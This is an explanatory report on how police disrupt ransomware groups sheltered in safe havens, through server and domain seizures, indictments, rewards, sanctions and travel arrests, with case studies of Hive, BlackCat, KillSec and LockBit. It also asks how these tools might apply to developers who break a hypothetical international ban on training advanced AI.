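# Disrupting Criminals in Safe Havens from Outside: Takedowns, Indictments, Rewards and Travel Arrests, and Their Use against AI Developers

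## Criminal havens and the tools that work from outside them

A criminal haven is a state that could act against an offender on its soil but neither prosecutes them nor hands them over to a country that would. The definition excludes states whose police lack the means to make an arrest. Havens matter a great deal in computer crime because a hacker can rob a company on another continent without leaving home. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) puts ransom payments to hackers in 2023 at over a billion dollars and notes that cyber criminals often work from countries where prosecution and extradition are unlikely.

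Governments have agreed in principle that criminal havens should end. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, *Combating the criminal misuse of information technologies* (2000). The resolution commended several measures against computer crime, including that states should "eliminate safe havens" for such criminals in law and practice. The next year, Russia and the United States both sponsored a follow-up draft in a General Assembly committee. The havens remained, and police in the victims' countries turned to measures that need no help from the protecting state. They seize servers, publish charges, offer rewards and arrest suspects who travel.

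The same measures might one day be used against AI developers. If a group of states banned training certain AI systems, and another state sheltered a developer who ignored the ban, police in the states with the ban would face much the same problem as they do with hackers.

### Why laws cross borders and police do not

International lawyers distinguish the power to make law from the power to enforce it. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing people aboard the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled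 for Turkey on the casting vote of the court's president.

In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the court said that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. The court found no similar prohibition on applying a state's laws and courts to acts abroad. A state has wide discretion to do this, as long as it arrests and tries people on its own territory. The judges added that the courts of many countries already treated an offence as committed on national soil if its effects occurred there.

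Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and many lawyers think the court overstated how freely a state may legislate for the rest of the world. Most would require some link to the state, such as harm within its borders or an accused who is its citizen. With ransomware the link is easy to show. An attacker in St Petersburg who locks the files of a hospital in Ohio has done harm in Ohio, so an American court may try the case. But American police may not go to St Petersburg to arrest the attacker, because a state's power to arrest, search and seize, called enforcement jurisdiction, ends at its borders unless another state consents.

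A state usually consents through extradition, the formal handing over of a suspect, and through mutual legal assistance treaties, under which states help with one another's investigations. Wilde and Landi point out that even with such a treaty, arrest and extradition are far from certain, and the paperwork can take months or years. With a haven, there may be no treaty at all. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues observe in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024) that the countries unlikely to prosecute attackers have often not joined the Budapest Convention, which gives its members a common legal framework for prosecuting cybercrime.

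### Russia's rule against extraditing citizens

Russia is the best-documented haven for hackers, partly because of its constitution. Article 61 of the *Constitution of the Russian Federation*, in the Russian Supreme Court's English text, provides that no citizen may be "deported out of the Russian Federation or extradited to another state", with no exception for grave crimes or treaty partners. A Russian government could not easily create an exception by signing an extradition treaty, because under Article 15 a treaty prevails over an ordinary statute, but the constitution has supreme legal force.

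Foreigners in Russia have less protection. Article 63 rules out extradition for political beliefs and for acts that are not crimes in Russia, and leaves other cases to federal law and treaties. The Russian authorities could therefore lawfully extradite a Ukrainian or Kazakh hacker living in Moscow if they chose to.

Article 61 is not unusual. The British minister Baroness Chalker said so in a written answer to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1995), adding that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions. A state with such a rule can still try its own citizens, using evidence that foreign police supply. Russia is a haven because it often does not do this, although Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by a threat-intelligence company, describes the protection it gives criminals as conditional and selective.

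### How a ransomware group works

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key the attacker holds. A ransomware group supplies this software to others and takes a share of the proceeds.

A handful of developers in Russia write the ransomware. They rent servers from hosting companies in several countries to run a control panel, a page for negotiating with victims and a leak site, where the group names victims and publishes their data. They recruit affiliates to do most of the break-ins. Affiliates are independent attackers who use the group's software and give the group a share of each ransom.

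One affiliate uses a stolen password to get into the network of a chain of dental clinics. Over several days he copies the patient records to a server he controls, then runs the software. The next morning, the clinics' staff find their files locked and a note with a link to the negotiation page. In what is called double extortion, the group can now both withhold the key the clinics need to work and threaten to publish the patient records on the leak site if they refuse to pay. In earlier work that Meurs and colleagues cite, victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers had also taken data.

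Suppose the clinics pay $500,000 in cryptocurrency, digital money that moves between holders without a bank. If the agreed split is 80 to 20, the affiliate keeps $400,000 and the developers get $100,000. Both must then launder the money, usually by passing it through a chain of accounts before changing it into ordinary currency. If the clinics had refused, the attackers would have named them on the leak site and then published the records. Researchers count attacks from these listings, so they mostly count victims who did not pay.

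LockBit, whose servers police seized in 2024, had this structure. Two features of it help police who cannot enter the haven. First, the developers may never leave Russia, but much of what they depend on is in other countries: rented servers, affiliates, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into cash. Second, the business depends on trust among people who know each other only by aliases. Affiliates have to believe that the developers will not cheat them or keep records that could identify them, and victims have to believe that paying will get them the key.

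### Four tools

In a takedown, police seize or disable the servers, domains (web addresses) or accounts an offender relies on. A public indictment can damage a suspect's reputation, because prosecutors unseal formal charges that attach a legal name, and often a photograph, to someone whom customers and partners knew only by an alias. In a reward offer, a government promises money, sometimes millions of dollars, for information about the suspect. This gives his colleagues, who usually have the best information, a reason to betray him. The threat of a travel arrest limits where a suspect can safely go, because police wait until he enters a country willing to detain him, much as the Turkish authorities could hold Lieutenant Demons once his ship had docked.

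In practice the effects overlap. A police officer interviewed by Meurs and colleagues thought losing a leak site mainly damaged the group's standing, and Wilde and Landi list creating distrust within criminal groups as one reason to hack their systems. Governments also impose sanctions, freeze cryptocurrency and give victims free decryption keys, often alongside one of the four tools.

Each tool requires something the haven does not control. Police need equipment within reach for a takedown and the suspect's real identity for an indictment. A reward works only if an insider wants the money and can expect to live safely afterwards. Travel arrests depend on the suspect wanting to go abroad, for a holiday or to see family.

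### A ban on AI training and a developer who ignores it

Suppose a group of states bans training AI systems above some limit and makes it a crime under each member's law. A company in a state outside the group trains a system above the limit, and that state's government neither stops the work nor hands anyone over. That company is a protected developer, and so is any person or public laboratory in the same position.

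No such ban exists. In December 2026 the British government still hoped to agree common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The think tank Chatham House warned in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that this would need the support of the United States and China. President Trump had told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar and Sanders's bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, has not passed. It would require American developers to get permits for advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it would also set prison terms of up to 20 years for the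 worst offenders.

Readers need three technical terms to follow the case. A training run is the computation, often lasting months on many thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. Model weights are the numbers that the run adjusts, up to trillions in a large model, and they determine how the finished model behaves. AI chips are processors designed for this kind of computation, and a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones.

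The most detailed draft of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities.

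An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need two years to reach the prohibited level. A thousand at half speed would need a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues give the 2025 price of 16 such chips as about $500,000, so a thousand would cost about $31 million. A protected developer under this draft could therefore be a fairly small company, though it would need far more chips to match the leading laboratories. Several existing models already exceed the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, exceeds it roughly fourfold. They also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

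A treaty of this kind binds governments, so police would still need a crime to charge. Under the draft, each member promises to prevent prohibited training within its own jurisdiction. Charging an engineer who works in a non-member state would require another law covering conduct abroad. The link to the prosecuting state would be harder to show than with ransomware, because there would be no domestic victim such as a hospital with locked files. The state would have to rely on the danger of the system or on the engineer's citizenship. The judges in the *Lotus* case mentioned both nationality and crimes against public safety as grounds for jurisdiction that even strict believers in territorial law accept.

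Extradition would also be harder. Most extradition law requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Hacking is a crime in Russia, whether or not the authorities prosecute it, but a state that never joined the ban would probably regard the training as lawful. It could therefore refuse to extradite foreigners as well as its own citizens.

The two cases also call for different measures of success. Police who fight ransomware have done something useful if fewer people lose money. Wilde and Landi quote the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's point that occasional bank robberies do not show that laws against theft have failed. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they insist that nobody may build it even once. Even if that forecast is too dark, the owner of a finished model can copy its weights, which are a file, and store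 them where no foreign police force will find them. Cutting the number of prohibited training runs from five to one would therefore achieve much less than the same cut in robberies, and a tool that takes effect only after a run is over may come too late.

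## How police seize servers and domains abroad

People who run a ransomware group from a safe haven often keep its servers elsewhere. Hive, a group that appeared in June 2021, rented some of its servers from a company in California. The FBI and its partners shut Hive down in January 2023, and court papers and official statements document most stages of the operation.

### The Hive takedown, step by step

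Police first have to find the servers. Hive ran its sites on Tor, a network that hides a server's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. So investigators look for mistakes outside Tor, such as a traceable rental payment or a reused email address. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that Hive's operators had leased their American servers using three email addresses that investigators had already linked to them.

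The next step is covert access, which in Hive's case came before the FBI had found all the machines. According to the official announcement, reproduced in Schmitz (2023), *Justice Department Thwarts ‘Hive’ Ransomware Scheme*, agents entered the group's network in late July 2022 and stayed for six months. They copied the keys that unlock victims' files and quietly gave more than 300 to victims then under attack and over 1,000 to earlier victims. The Justice Department says this spared victims $130 million in ransom demands. That figure probably overstates the savings, since many victims refuse to pay or negotiate a lower ransom.

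Hive kept attacking victims while the agents watched. Attorney General Merrick Garland mentioned one in California, attacked around December 30, and another in Florida, attacked about two weeks before the announcement. An earlier seizure would have spared such victims, but it would also have cut off the supply of decryption keys. Garland said the FBI decided to act after finding servers in Los Angeles where Hive stored critical information, according to The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future.

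Because those machines were in the United States, the agents needed only an ordinary search warrant. The HIPAA Journal reports that there were two dedicated servers and one virtual server (a rented share of a larger machine). The Justice Department's *Warrant by Telephone of Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) let the agents search the servers at the data centre or take them to a laboratory, and make forensic copies, which can include files that the owner has deleted. They could look for messages between Hive and its victims, login records, the keys to Hive's Tor sites and anything that revealed an affiliate's identity or location. They could also collect the customer's exchanges with the hosting company's support staff. The agents had 120 days to finish the search and needed another warrant to seize evidence of unrelated crimes.

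An American warrant has no force in Germany or the Netherlands. To seize a server abroad, the investigating country asks the country where the server is located, and police there seize it under their own law. German and Dutch police did this in the Hive case. The EU agency Europol helps coordinate such work among police, and another EU agency, Eurojust, helps coordinate it among prosecutors and judges.

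Police try to seize everything at once, because an operator who sees one server disappear can wipe the others or move the data. The FBI took Hive's Los Angeles servers on the night of January 25, 2023, and by the next day a police notice had replaced the group's leak site. Police use such notices to warn affiliates that investigators may have their messages and to tell victims whom to call. A year later, police went further with LockBit, using its seized sites to publish their own announcements, as SecurityWeek's *More LockBit Hackers Arrested, Unmasked as Law Enforcement Seizes Servers* describes.

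Police can still use the copied data after the sites are gone. The FBI announced no arrests in the Hive case, but Fortune (2023) reported that officials were mapping the group's administrators and affiliates to prosecute them.

Hive did not resume attacks under its own name. But later in 2023 a group called Hunters International appeared with Hive's software and denied being Hive under a new name, according to Dark Reading's *'Hunters International' Cyberattackers Take Over Hive Ransomware*. Hunters said it had bought the code. The security company Group-IB later found that Hunters' administrators planned to relaunch as World Leaks, which would steal data without encrypting it. Group-IB thinks some of these people may have worked for Hive, The Record reports, but the evidence is similar code, which a buyer would also have had. The takedown ended Hive's business under an established name,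 though the people behind it may have continued elsewhere.

### Seizing a domain without touching the server

A domain name is an entry in a directory. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the name to find the number of the server to contact. Two kinds of company maintain these entries. A registrar sells names to customers, and a registry keeps the master list of all names with a given ending. The registry for .com is Verisign, a company in Virginia.

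Police seize a domain by taking a court order to its registrar or registry, which then changes the domain's entry to point to a police server. They don't have to find the offender's server or enter the country where it is located. An American court can therefore redirect a .com address whose server is in St Petersburg, but not a .ru address, because the registry for .ru is in Russia.

Redirecting a domain's traffic can also help police disrupt a botnet, a network of infected computers. Criminals often control a botnet by having each computer contact a certain domain for instructions. If police hold the domain, the computers contact the police instead, which reveals how many there are and where. The Justice Department used this method in 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million computers to steal banking details. According to Wilde and Landi, the department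 seized 29 domains, redirected the traffic to its own servers and sent back a command that stopped the malicious software. Companies such as Microsoft have won similar court orders in civil suits by arguing that the criminals infringed their intellectual property and damaged their brands.

A domain seizure on its own leaves the offender's server running with its data intact, and anyone who knows the server's IP address can still reach it. The offender can buy another domain for a few dollars and tell customers about it within the hour. Seizing a domain would not disrupt a training run for an AI model, because training needs no public web address.

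Tor sites have no registrar or registry. A Tor address ends in .onion, and the characters before the ending are a public cryptographic key. The owner keeps the matching private key secret, because anyone who holds it can publish a signed entry that directs visitors to a server of their choice. Police therefore need a copy of the private key to seize such a site.

### BlackCat and the shared keys

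The FBI obtained 946 such key pairs from BlackCat, also known as AlphV, one of the most active ransomware groups of 2023. According to an agent's affidavit in the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023), investigators first gained access to the group's control panel through a confidential informant. BlackCat had advertised for affiliates on a public forum. The informant applied, satisfied the recruiter with answers to some technical questions and received a login.

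Under a separate search warrant, agents used the panel and learned how it worked. For each victim, an affiliate could see the ransom demanded, the discount, the deadline, the payment address and the chat with the victim. The affidavit says investigators then "gained visibility" into the network and collected the keys, but it doesn't explain how. The FBI had also developed a decryption tool, which it offered to over 400 victims.

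On December 19, 2023, an FBI notice replaced BlackCat's leak site. Soon afterwards, some visitors saw a message from the group saying it had "unseized" the page, while others still saw the FBI's notice. The FBI had copied the site's private keys, but BlackCat still had them too. Steven Murdoch, a security engineer at University College London, explained in The Record's *AlphV claims to have ‘unseized’ its darkweb domain from the FBI* that when two parties hold the same private key, Tor accepts whichever entry arrived last, so each side could keep replacing the other's.

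BlackCat also retaliated by announcing that affiliates could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants, except in countries of the former Soviet Union. The earlier ban had not protected hospitals very well, since the affidavit already listed medical facilities among the victims, but two months later the group crippled Change Healthcare, an American company that processes payments for pharmacies. According to Wilde and Landi, the company may have paid $22 million. They also report that the decryption tool spared victims nearly $70 million in demands, so the operation helped victims even though it failed to stop the group.

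Neither the Hive nor the BlackCat announcement included the arrest of a leader. Hive's members stopped using the name, while BlackCat's kept working under theirs. This suggests that the result of a takedown depends partly on whether the offenders decide the old brand is still worth repairing.

### Why offenders rent servers in states that cooperate

Many criminal groups keep servers in countries whose police will seize them. When police acted against the Ragnar Locker ransomware group in October 2023, they took down nine servers: five in the Netherlands, two in Germany and two in Sweden, according to Eurojust (2023).

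Criminals rent servers in these countries for mostly practical reasons. The countries have large data centres with fast connections, and anyone can rent a server there online in a few minutes, often under a false name. An affiliate who steals several terabytes of patient records needs a fast connection to upload them. Traffic to a well-known Dutch hosting company also looks ordinary, whereas a security team might block traffic to an obscure Russian one. If police seize the server, a group with good backups loses little more than the rent and a few days' work. The seizure does serious damage when the server holds keys, messages or customer records.

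Middlemen make it harder to trace who is renting a server. In 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull, a company in the Philippines that bought internet addresses from major cloud services and hosted scam websites on them. The Treasury said Funnull was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI (cited in Uren, 2025, *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*). A cloud company that sells to such a middleman knows who its customer is but not whose websites the customer is hosting.

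Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, charge more and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. That promise gives customers little protection if the machines are in the Netherlands, where police can seize them with a warrant. If the machines are in a haven, foreign police cannot serve a warrant there, and local police will not do it for them. Foreign police can still seize domains registered elsewhere, remove relay servers outside the haven and persuade other companies to stop doing business with the host. But they cannot reach the main server or its data unless they hack it.

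Criminal services sometimes exaggerate their immunity. First VPN Service hid its customers' internet addresses and advertised on Russian-speaking crime forums as a way to evade the police. France and the Netherlands led an operation that disrupted it, after an investigation begun in December 2021, according to The Hacker News.

### Hacking a machine in an unknown country

If agents have a stolen login for a server on Tor, they cannot tell whether the machine is in Ohio, Amsterdam or Moscow until they have searched it. Lawyers disagree about whether sending commands from Florida to a machine abroad breaks the *Lotus* rule, which bars a state from exercising power on another state's territory.

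American investigators used to face a similar problem at home, because until 2016 a judge could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only within the judge's own district. In 2015 the FBI seized a server in North Carolina that hosted a child abuse site, ran the site for two weeks and sent software to more than 1,300 visitors' devices to identify them. Some defendants successfully argued that the warrant for these searches was invalid outside the district where the judge had issued it.

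A late 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one warrant cover remote searches of any number of machines if the suspects have used technical means to hide where the machines are, or if the victims' computers are in five or more districts. An FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department quotes the rule as covering information "within or outside that district". That wording determines which American judge may sign the warrant. It does not mention foreign countries, although a hidden machine may well be in one.

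Wilde and Landi favour police hacking, with reservations. They set out the arguments in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and in *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, a commentary for the British think tank RUSI. One argument for it is necessity. They quote the legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour, who pointed out that police who do not know where a machine is cannot notify its host country or ask for consent. If the law required consent first, any offender who used Tor would be safe.

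They also compare police with the likely alternative, the armed forces. Police usually need a judge's approval and may have to defend their methods in open court, whereas military operations are secret. A foreign government is less likely to treat a police search as an act of aggression. Even a short interruption can spare some victims while the group rebuilds.

The first objection is sovereignty. Wilde and Landi write that states broadly agree that hacking across borders can violate it, though they also accept that it is often justified. A friendly government might forgive the FBI for disabling a server on its soil by mistake, but an adversary might not care whether the intruder was a police officer or a soldier. International custom also develops from what states tolerate, so if Western governments establish that police may search hidden machines anywhere, Russian and Chinese police could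 claim the same right over machines in Ohio.

Other critics worry about the people whose computers the police enter. In several operations police have sent commands to victims' machines to delete malicious software, often without telling the owners first. The lawyer Timothy Edgar accepts that the government needs to do this but thinks it stretches criminal warrants "beyond recognition". The police's own software may not have had any outside testing, and it is unclear who would pay if it broke a hospital's network. Police who buy software flaws for this work, or keep them secret, may also encourage the trade in them. The American practice rests on a rule of court procedure that a later judgment could narrow. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, by contrast, expressly authorises and limits what it calls "equipment interference".

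The necessity argument seems sound for the first search, but it weakens once that search reveals where the machine is. If it is in Amsterdam, the agents can ask the Dutch police to seize it lawfully. But if the machine is in Moscow, they know they are acting in Russia without consent and must defend the operation on other grounds, such as the harm it prevents.

### KillSec, whose members lived within reach

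KillSec was a smaller ransomware group than Hive or BlackCat, and one of the cheapest to join. In *Authorities dismantle KillSec group, arrest members across Europe*, Cimpanu (2026) reports that affiliates paid $250 to join and kept 88% of each ransom. Since 2024 the group and its affiliates had launched about 1,000 attacks, at least half of which succeeded.

Police in several countries began investigating the KillSec ransomware group in early 2025. At the end of September 2026 they seized five servers and searched eight houses in Greece, Romania, Britain and Spain, according to *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026). They arrested the suspected leader, a 16-year-old Romanian living in Alicante, along with a second suspect in Romania and a Dutch citizen in Britain. The United States has asked Britain to extradite the Dutch suspect over an attack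 on a company in Puerto Rico. Police also took over the group's leak site and secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data, according to *Police Shut Down KillSec Ransomware, Identify Alleged Teen Leader* (Kovacs, 2026).

KillSec was still naming new victims three days before the seizure. The police used much the same methods as in the other two cases and seized a modest amount of technical material. The important difference was that the suspects lived in countries where police could arrest them. It is too early to know whether the remaining affiliates have moved to other groups, which they could easily do.

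### Operation Endgame and the services that criminals share

Police forces, mostly from Europe and North America, have jointly run a campaign called Operation Endgame since 2024. It concentrates on suppliers whose services many ransomware groups use. An affiliate may buy stolen passwords from one supplier, use another's software to get into a company's network, and check with a third that antivirus programs will miss the ransomware. Removing a popular supplier can therefore hinder dozens of groups at once, including groups the police have not identified.

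In May 2025, as Uren recounts, police acted against all three kinds of supplier. They took down AVCheck, where criminals had tested their software against antivirus programs for over a decade, and Lumma, the leading program for stealing passwords. They also disrupted seven programs that criminals use to gain initial access to a network. Courts issued arrest warrants for 20 people, according to ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators*. The campaign also has cartoons with Russian subtitles that mock named criminals and invite others to give up crime.

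The latest phase became public on November 12, 2026. In *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, Otto (2026) reports that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains used by three malicious programs. One of them, Gootloader, hid in fake legal documents on hacked websites. The US Justice Department says Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and helped attackers reach at least 44 American ransomware victims. It accounted for only 14 of the seized servers but 218 of the domains. Police also cleaned 681 hacked websites that had been spreading it.

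The campaign also targeted StealC, which copies passwords from infected computers. Police had already acted against it in June 2026, in a phase that recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). StealC's users then set up new servers, which is why the campaign has to continue. The Dutch police have been watching for these servers since, and *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) reports that 102 had been removed by November, 80 of them by the Dutch.

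Bumblebee and TrickBot, two programs that give attackers initial access to a victim's system, also recovered after police disrupted them in May 2024, and police had to disrupt them again a year later. Uren welcomes the repeated strikes but doubts that police will bring many of the people responsible to justice while Russia shelters them. Seizing a server takes police months of investigation and requires the cooperation of several governments, while a supplier who remains free can rent another the same day.

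## The LockBit operation and what followed, 2024 to 2026

LockBit began in late 2019 under the name ABCD, and by 2022 its software was the most widely used ransomware in the world, according to Eurojust (2024). *Operation Cronos*, by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), estimates that the group was behind a quarter of all ransomware attacks in the year before police moved against it. The NCA led the international operation of the same name. *Unveiling the Fallout*, by the security company Trend Micro, estimates LockBit's share of attacks in 2023 at 25 to 33%.

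According to records that police later took from LockBit's systems, affiliates generated more than 7,000 custom copies of the ransomware between June 2022 and February 2024. The targets included over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, and at least 2,110 victims entered some kind of negotiation, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

American estimates of LockBit's ransoms rose sharply once investigators had the records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and U.K. Disrupt LockBit Ransomware Variant* gave a total of over $120 million in February 2024. In May, the department's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* gave a total of at least $500 million. The higher figure is consistent with prosecutors' allegation that LockBit's administrator usually took 20% of each ransom and received at least $100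 million.

LockBit's standing among criminals had begun to slip before the police acted. Exploit and XSS, two long-established crime forums, had banned LockBitSupp, the alias the administrator used to speak for the group. A broker who sold access to hacked networks had also complained publicly of not being paid properly. But recruitment was rising. Trend Micro found that 20 affiliates registered in December 2023, up from about ten a month over the previous year and a half. The FBI seized BlackCat's leak site that same month, and LockBitSupp was openly inviting BlackCat's affiliates to join LockBit.

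### Thirty-four servers in eight countries

The French authorities had brought the case to Eurojust in April 2022, and ten countries eventually took part. The NCA, working closely with the FBI, got inside LockBit's network. At about 8 p.m. London time on February 19, 2024, several of the group's Tor sites stopped working. An hour later they displayed a notice that the NCA was in control.

Police took down 34 servers in the Netherlands, Germany, Finland, France, Switzerland, Australia, the United States and Britain, according to Eurojust. None was in Russia. The Australian Federal Police reported the same number in *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals*. The National Crime Agency counted 28 in *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, but included only affiliates' servers. It separately listed the servers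 behind StealBit, a tool that affiliates used to copy victims' data, and these may account for the other six. The FBI had two warrants from New Jersey for StealBit servers in the United States.

The NCA also took over the control panel that affiliates used to build their attacks and obtained the platform's source code. Authorities froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Investigators had over 1,000 decryption keys at first and over 2,500 by May. By then, the NCA had contacted nearly 240 British victims to offer help. Police in Japan, Britain and the United States also developed free decryption tools.

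Two suspects were in custody by the next morning, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Australian police credited the French gendarmerie with the arrests, which would have needed the consent of the Polish and Ukrainian governments. American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing two Russians, Artur Sungatov and Ivan Kondratyev, of using LockBit against American companies. The Treasury sanctioned both men, but neither was in custody.

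The NCA identified 194 affiliates in the seized records. Trend Micro examined the published list and counted 193 accounts besides the administrator's. Several looked like test accounts, so the number of people was probably a little lower. Most of the usernames were common first names that the affiliates were unlikely to have used elsewhere, so a reader could not have identified anyone from the list alone. But police also had the affiliates' chats with victims and the data that LockBit collected when affiliates registered.

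### Turning the leak site on its owners

LockBit's leak site was known for its countdown timers, which showed victims how long they had before the group published their data. The NCA kept the site's design but replaced its contents for a week with police announcements, free help for victims and screenshots from inside LockBit's systems, some of them released when a timer ran out. It then closed the site.

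Police aimed much of this material at affiliates. Anyone who logged in to the control panel saw a personal message saying that police had taken control and might be in touch. The screenshots showed that investigators could read negotiations with victims and see which existing affiliate had referred a new one, so an affiliate would have understood that police had a record of his work and perhaps of who had vouched for him.

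Other disclosures showed that police had found data on LockBit's systems that it had promised to delete once victims paid. Prosecutors allege that the administrator kept the copies himself. The NCA later concluded that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment, and found that some victims had bought decryption software that did not work.

This gave future victims a good reason not to pay, which would hurt affiliates too. Criminals seem to have been less shocked. Trend Micro, which was monitoring the forums, saw members remark that of course LockBit had kept data that was still valuable.

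Police also set a timer and promised to reveal LockBitSupp's identity when it ran out. He had previously offered $10 million to anyone who could discover it, and he responded by doubling the offer, which seems to have won some admiration on the forums. When the timer ran out, police published only a vague statement that he had been in contact with law enforcement, without naming him. Many forum members found this an anticlimax, but less than an hour later people on Telegram were repeating rumors that he was an informer.

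In May, prosecutors alleged that after the seizure, the administrator had offered police his services in exchange for the identities of rival ransomware operators, whom he called his "enemies".

### Back online in five days

LockBitSupp told affiliates that he had kept a copy of the group's data, and new leak sites opened on February 24. They listed the FBI as their first victim. When the countdown on that listing reached zero, the site displayed a long statement from LockBitSupp instead of any FBI data. He blamed the break-in on a flaw in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Forum members pointed out that the flaw had been public for more than six months and that his new site still ran on PHP. Some suspected that the police were running the site.

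The new site made LockBit's recovery look stronger than it was. It had listed 95 victims by the time Trend Micro published its analysis. Trend Micro compared the names with older listings, checked the dates on the leaked files, and found that more than two-thirds came from attacks that LockBit had carried out before the seizure. Others had recently appeared on other groups' sites, mostly BlackCat's. Names went up in batches, which suggested that one person was adding them, and someone had altered folders to make old data look recent.

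Trend Micro's security software provided a second kind of evidence by recording the attacks it detected on customers' systems. After excluding attacks by outsiders using a leaked copy of LockBit's software, the company saw a clear drop in LockBit infections. In the three weeks after the seizure, it found one small cluster of new attacks, aimed at South Korea, in which an attacker demanded only $2,800. Trend Micro had contributed research to the police operation and had some interest in its success. But anyone could check for recycled victims, and the NCA reached the same view of the new leak site.

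In a forum dispute, LockBitSupp revealed that he had checked all his affiliates' activity for infiltrators, removed affiliates with no ransom payments, and begun to demand a deposit from new recruits. One broker who sold access to hacked networks announced that he would not deal with anyone from LockBit.

### Dmitry Khoroshev named

On May 7, 2024, the British, American and Australian governments identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from Voronezh, Russia. American prosecutors unsealed 26 charges against him, with a combined maximum sentence of 185 years. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, in addition to an earlier offer of up to $10 million for identifying LockBit's leaders. Khoroshev has not stood trial, and the charges remain allegations.

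All three governments also imposed sanctions on Khoroshev, which freeze any assets he has within their reach and bar him from travelling to their countries. The American sanctions, announced in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024), could also reduce the group's income, because Americans generally may not do business with a person under sanctions. If Khoroshev took a fifth of each ransom, an American company that paid LockBit would be sending him money and could face a penalty.

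The NCA used the occasion to embarrass the group further. In December 2022 an affiliate had attacked a children's hospital. LockBitSupp apologised, gave the hospital free decryption software and said the attacker had broken the rules and was no longer in the programme. But according to the NCA, the affiliate stayed until the seizure, built 127 attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms.

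The NCA also reported discouraging figures for anyone thinking of joining LockBit. Of the 194 affiliates, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. Up to 114 people had therefore paid thousands to join, made nothing and ended up on a police list.

### What caused the fall in 2024

The NCA reported on the same day that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February, and that the number of active affiliates had dropped to 69. The remaining attacks seemed to come from less skilled affiliates and to do less damage. These are the best early figures on the operation's effect, but they come from the agency that ran it and cover less than three months, and the 73% applies only to Britain. They also cover only LockBit, so an affiliate who left to attack the same kinds of victims for another group would count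 as a success.

Naming Khoroshev cannot have caused the fall, and neither can the charges, sanctions and reward announced with it, because the NCA had measured the fall before any of them were public. The fall must have resulted from what happened from February onwards, together with any decline already under way.

Some of those effects clearly came from seizing the servers. One forum member, apparently an affiliate, complained that it had disrupted three of his attacks in progress. Police also gave victims decryption keys, which they could not have done without access to LockBit's systems. But losing the servers kept the group offline for only five days, and LockBitSupp had money to rent more.

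Trend Micro thinks exposure did the lasting damage, because affiliates who no longer trust a group have plenty of others to join. It argues that LockBit would probably have recovered quickly from an ordinary takedown. The talk of informers and LockBitSupp's search for infiltrators support this explanation. So does the case of BlackCat, which kept attacking after a seizure that involved no comparable campaign of exposure. Hive is a counterexample, since its members gave up the name after a fairly conventional takedown.

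The effects of seizure and exposure in the LockBit case cannot really be separated. Police put their notice on the sites an hour after the sites failed, and everything they published came from the systems they had entered. An affiliate who left in March might have been reacting to the lost servers, the message on his control panel, the two arrests or the forum bans from before the operation. The broker who refused to work with LockBit may have feared the police or heard that the group did not pay.

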